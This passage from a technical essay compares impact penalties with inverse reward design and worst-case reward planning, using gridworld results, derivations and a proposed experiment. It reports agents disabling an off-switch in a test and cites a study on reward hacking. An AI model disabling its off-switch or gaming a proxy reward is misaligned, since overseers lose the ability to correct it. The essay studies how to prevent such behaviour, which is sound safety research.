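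*Stepwise inaction*, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, avoids both problems, but it doesn't penalize side effects that doing nothing would also cause. On a winding road, doing nothing would crash the car and spill any coffee inside, so a robot driver would get no penalty for spilling the coffee.

Turner and colleagues used this baseline in five gridworlds, each with one side effect to avoid.

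| Method | Crate stuck in a corner | Bumping into a person | Disabling the off-switch | Putting a rescued vase back | Blocking a pallet on its way to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility preservation | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided |
| Relative reachability | Avoided | Avoided | Failed | Failed | Avoided |
| Ordinary Q-learning | Failed | Failed | Failed | Avoided | Avoided |

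Relative reachability's two failures come from design choices that could be changed. It failed on the vase because this test used the never-acted baseline, which Krakovna and colleagues later replaced with stepwise inaction. It also penalizes only lost options. Disabling an off-switch loses no options compared with being shut down, so the robot receives no penalty for it. Attainable utility preservation penalizes gains as well as losses, so a robot using it leaves the switch alone.

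### What a penalty costs

To compute relative reachability exactly, the agent needs a value for every pair of states. A 50-by-50 grid has 2,500 positions and 6.25 million pairs. With one movable box, it has about 6.25 million states and 39 trillion pairs. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that the exact measure is not tractable beyond gridworlds. Their agent also needs a simulator to work out the baseline.

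Attainable utility preservation needs much less computation and memory, because the agent learns only one extra value function per auxiliary reward. Turner and colleagues used 30 auxiliary rewards by default and found that five were enough. On the 50-by-50 grid, with four moves and a do-nothing action, 30 value functions contain 375,000 numbers.

If each value function counts as one planning problem, this agent solves 31 in every new environment, 30 for the auxiliary rewards and one for the task. In the earlier example, inverse reward design solved 10,101 for inference, but with the per-step minimum it then solves only one per environment. Its total would fall below the penalty method's at about the 337th environment, or at the fourth if inference used answers to questions drawn from a stored pool of 100 proxies. These figures are rough because the training environment may be much smaller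 than the new ones.

The designer also has to choose ρ. For each penalty and map, Krakovna and colleagues trained for 10,000 episodes with each of eight values from 0.1 to 300 and kept the value with the best score. That score reflects the designer's true preferences, and the experimenters could see it although the robot could not. Their results therefore show what a well-tuned penalty can achieve, but not what a designer would get in an environment nobody has foreseen.

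Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high penalty coefficient, ρ, and lowering it until the robot does something useful. The way they scale the penalty helps to show where to start. In their maps, reaching the goal is worth 1 and ends the episode. The robot then can't collect any auxiliary reward, so the scaled penalty is 1 and the net reward is 1 − ρ, which means a robot with ρ above 1 never finishes its task.

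A method from 2026 adjusts the coefficient during deployment. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt the attainable-utility penalty and update ρ after every action:

new ρ = ρ + step size × (observed loss − target loss rate)

With a target of 5% and a step size of 0.1, a harmful action raises ρ by 0.095 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005, so it takes 19 harmless actions to offset a harmful one. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run loss rate ends up at or below the target, whatever situations the agent meets. They compared this rule with a fixed coefficient in a gridworld where animals become more and less common with the seasons. The two agents did harm on about the same share of steps (22.9% with the adaptive rule and 22.5% with the fixed coefficient), but the adaptive agent earned a total reward of 70, compared with 62 for the fixed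 one.

The rule requires an action known to be safe and feedback after each step on whether the agent did harm. Overman and Bayati add that controlling a long-run rate is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes. Rob gets no such feedback about lava, and might not survive the first loss that would make the controller more cautious.

### When the worst case is itself a penalty

For some sets of candidate rewards, worst-case planning and planning with a penalty are the same calculation. Let w̄ be the mean weights and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how widely each weight is spread and how the weights vary together. Suppose the agent considers every set of weights w inside an ellipsoid around the mean:

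(w − w̄)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (w − w̄) ≤ κ²

The number κ sets the size of the ellipsoid. Every w inside it can be written as w̄ + κΣ^½u, where u is a vector of length at most 1. If μ is a plan's expected feature counts, the plan's value is

w · μ = w̄ · μ + κ u · (Σ^½μ)

Only u can vary. The value is lowest when u has length 1 and points in the opposite direction to Σ^½μ, and the last term is then −κ times the length of Σ^½μ. Therefore

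min w · μ = w̄ · μ − κ√(μᵀΣμ)

The worst case is the plan's mean reward minus κ standard deviations of that reward. In the two-route example, the short route has a mean of 2.2 and a standard deviation of 8.3, so the agent switches to the long route once κ exceeds 0.26. When κ is 1.95, the short route scores −14, the same as under the minimum. Unlike a coefficient on the variance, κ does not depend on the units of reward.

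Measuring from a reference point replaces μ with μ − μ₀, where μ₀ is the reference's feature counts. The penalty becomes

κ√((μ − μ₀)ᵀ Σ (μ − μ₀))

This has the same parts as an impact penalty. The training feature counts are the baseline, the square root measures the deviation from it, and κ is the coefficient. But the deviation measure here comes from the reward posterior, whereas Krakovna and colleagues and Turner and colleagues define theirs without using the proxy. Crossing more dirt than in training adds only a small penalty if the posterior has little uncertainty about dirt's reward, while crossing a single cell of lava adds a large one. The starting reward also differs, since w̄ is the posterior mean and not the proxy.

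Taking the minimum at each step is even closer to adding an ordinary penalty. If each feature marks one terrain, every cell's reward falls by κ times the standard deviation of its terrain's weight. With κ at 2, a lava cell loses 10 if the lava weight has a standard deviation of 5, and a dirt cell loses 0.4 if the dirt weight has a standard deviation of 0.2.

The per-step penalty is larger than the whole-plan penalty when a plan crosses several unfamiliar terrains whose weights are independent. If a plan crosses one cell of each of two such terrains, and each weight has a standard deviation of 5, the whole-plan penalty is κ√50, or about 7.1κ, and the per-step penalty is 10κ. If it crosses two cells of the same terrain instead, both penalties are 10κ.

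Like the variance, the standard deviation counts unusually high rewards as risk, so the ellipsoid misrepresents a lopsided posterior.

### Reward uncertainty and policy regularisers

A *policy regulariser* is a penalty on a policy's action probabilities, usually one that discourages the agent from being too predictable. Researchers mostly use regularisers to encourage exploration or stabilise learning. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) proves that such penalties also protect against errors in the reward.

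The theorem assumes that the agent knows how its environment responds, and that the rewards at each state can vary within their own set, independently of other states. A policy's worst-case value then equals its value under the estimated reward minus a regulariser at each state, which is the most the policy could lose there given its action probabilities. If the set is a ball of radius α, the regulariser is α‖π‖, where ‖π‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared action probabilities. With four actions, a policy that always takes the same one loses α, while one that chooses evenly loses α/2. The agent spreads its choices across actions because the rewards of all four are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction.

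In inverse reward design the reward depends only on the cell, so the agent can't hedge by varying its actions. The regulariser therefore reduces to a fixed amount per cell, which is the ellipsoid's per-step penalty. The theorem does not cover the whole-plan penalty, because all lava cells share one weight and their rewards are therefore not independent.

The theorem also gives a new interpretation of attainable utility preservation, which subtracts ρ times a penalty from each action's reward. This is the same as planning for the worst case when the proxy may be wrong by up to that amount, separately for each state and action. The interpretation fits Turner and colleagues' remark that the coefficient ρ loosely expresses how wrong the designer thinks the proxy might be. The penalty treats the proxy as least reliable where an action would most change the agent's options, whereas inverse reward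 design treats it as least reliable where the training environment gave no evidence.

The equivalence can save a lot of computation. On a 5-by-5 grid with uncertain transitions and rewards, Derman and colleagues evaluated a policy in 0.02 seconds with a regulariser and in 54.8 seconds by solving for the worst case at every step. Inverse reward design would gain far less, since finding the lowest sample for each cell is already quick.

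*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) drops the assumption that states are independent and considers any objective that is concave in how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. Concave means that a mixture of two plans scores at least as well as the average of their scores. Maximising such an objective is equivalent to planning against an opponent who chooses the reward function but incurs a penalty that depends on the choice. The mean reward minus κ√(μᵀΣμ) is concave, so this result covers the whole-plan ellipsoid. The paper also proves that the resulting policy is optimal for the reward the opponent picks, so the penalised agent acts like an ordinary planner with one pessimistic reward function.

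Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, work out which reward changes the common regularisers guard against. One such regulariser, the KL divergence, penalises a policy π for departing from a reference policy π₀. With a penalty of strength τ, the worst-case change subtracts τ ln(π/π₀) from each action's reward. Suppose the reference policy picks each of two actions half the time and the agent picks the first 90% of the time. The worst-case change then subtracts 0.59τ from the first action's reward and adds 1.61τ to the second's. Under any reward change that the penalty guards against, the policy earns at least its penalised score.

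In *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, Derman, Men and colleagues (2023) find the same worst-case rewards with a different derivation. They note that Brekelmans and colleagues' set of possible rewards is larger and might produce more conservative plans when the solver is approximate.

An off-the-shelf regulariser still cannot replace a reward posterior. The KL penalty guards against losses on whichever actions the agent favours, whether the terrain is dirt or lava. To avoid lava in particular, the agent needs a penalty that is larger where the reward is less certain.

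### Dividing by the uncertainty

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, makes the uncertainty penalty part of learning, but divides where the ellipsoid formula subtracts:

score = mean value / (1 + coefficient × uncertainty)

The uncertainty combines disagreement among several value estimates with disagreement among people who rate the rewards. Singha tested the method on a 10-by-10 grid with three traps, which give reward under the proxy but are bad under the true reward. In the last 100 episodes, the agent visited traps 274 times, compared with about 4,290 for a standard deep Q-learning agent. In a separate test, the baseline hit the trap 16.2 times and the full method about zero. An agent that measured both kinds of uncertainty but didn't act on them hit it 13.5 times.

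But the experiment made the traps easy to detect. Its three raters were programs, and one gave erratic ratings specifically in the traps, so high uncertainty marked the places to avoid. The agent also earned only 1.23 per episode on the larger grid. Singha attributes this to the agent avoiding the traps, but the goal alone is worth 10, so the agent may seldom have reached it.

Singha chose division because it never turns a positive value negative, which keeps learning stable. This is a drawback for a cautious planner, because the short route, with a mean of 2.2, always scores above the long route's 0 however large the uncertainty becomes, so the agent always risks the lava. Division also makes bad plans look better as uncertainty grows. A plan with a mean of −10 scores −5 once the uncertainty doubles the denominator.

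### Side effects already present in training

Krakovna and colleagues accept that inverse reward design helps with side effects that arise when an agent enters a state it didn't encounter in training. They object that the method assumes the proxy reward is correct in the training environment, so it doesn't address side effects that the proxy already causes there.

Under the observation model, the problem seems worse than they say. Suppose that in training the direct path takes two steps and breaks a vase, a detour takes four steps, and each step is worth −1. The designer forgets about the vase and writes a proxy that takes the direct path. The agent's prior gives equal probability to a broken vase being worth −10 or 0, and its β is 0.5. A designer would write this proxy with probability 0.018 if a broken vase is worth −10, and with probability 0.731 if it is worth 0. The posterior probability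 that the vase matters therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.02. The agent treats the designer's oversight as evidence that she doesn't mind broken vases, and it will use this posterior in every new environment. An agent with a relative reachability penalty and ρ above 4 would take the detour from the start.

There are three good replies to this objection to inverse reward design. The method assumes that the designer is *likely* to choose well in training, not that the proxy is correct. With β at 0.1, the posterior falls only to 0.36, and a cautious planner would still avoid vases. The agent also learns the wrong lesson only if it misjudges which proxies the designer considered. If it knew that they all ignored vases, the posterior would stay at 0.5. Finally, a designer who watches the robot in training can see the vase break and revise the proxy. But the last two replies require someone to notice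 the omission or allow for it in advance, and a penalty does not.

Undiscounted relative reachability and penalties based on random auxiliary rewards do not discourage harms that leave the agent's options intact, such as driving through a private garden. The Lavaland experiments measured failure by contact with lava, but if a robot can cross the lava undamaged, every cell is as easy to reach afterwards as before. Relative reachability would therefore not penalize the crossing, and random auxiliary rewards would give the robot no more reason to avoid lava than to avoid dirt. Either penalty would help only if the lava destroyed or trapped the robot.

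A penalty also discourages change that nobody minds. Krakovna and colleagues concede that penalising gains as well as losses, which protects the off-switch, can get in the way of desirable change. They answer the general complaint by noting that a large enough task reward, such as the one for making an omelette, outweighs the penalty. Whether it does depends on ρ. The range of ρ in which the agent breaks eggs but not vases (4 to 100 in the example above) would shrink if the omelette were worth less or the way around the vase were longer.

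The proxy often contains evidence that could settle such cases. A designer who rewards omelettes has shown that broken eggs are acceptable, and one who steers the robot around grass has shown that grass matters. Impact penalties don't use this evidence. Turner and colleagues defend doing without it by arguing that designers may not be able to specify a reasonable set of possible true rewards. Their method requires neither such a set nor a linear reward, and it preserved the right options even with random auxiliary rewards. This is a serious argument against inverse reward design, which depends heavily on its prior.

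An agent could combine the two by treating impact as one more feature and inferring its weight from the proxy, with a prior that makes the weight negative. This would remove the need to tune ρ by hand, but it would not fully answer Krakovna and colleagues' objection, because a vase broken in training would lower the agent's estimate of how much impact matters.

### An experiment that would compare them

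The published tests do not compare the two approaches with each other. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared their cautious robots with a literal optimiser, while Krakovna and colleagues and Turner and colleagues compared penalties with one another and with agents without penalties. A direct comparison would need maps where each approach is expected to fail.

| Situation | Worst-case planning with a reward posterior | Impact penalty |
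|---|---|---|
| A vase on the shortest path in training, which the proxy ignores | Breaks vases | Spares them |
| New terrain that the designer dislikes but the robot can cross unharmed | Avoids it | Crosses it |
| New terrain that the designer likes | Avoids it | Crosses it |
| A task that requires an irreversible change, which the proxy rewards | Makes the change | Depends on the coefficient |

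These entries are predictions. In a test of them, people who don't know about the later maps should write the proxies, because the objection depends on what designers overlook. Each method should get the same number of tuning runs on a separate set of maps, and nobody should adjust ρ, β or κ after seeing the test maps. The score should be the true reward for the whole trip, not just contact with harmful terrain. The test should also include the two robots missing from the Lavaland comparison, one that plans for the posterior mean and one that avoids anything new.

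The experimenters could then vary how often each situation occurs and find the mix at which one method starts to outperform the other. The extra computation for the posterior would be hard to justify if worst-case planning did better only when nearly all new terrain was harmful. The penalty needs little computation, but that advantage would be misleading if the penalty did better only with a coefficient tuned on the test maps.
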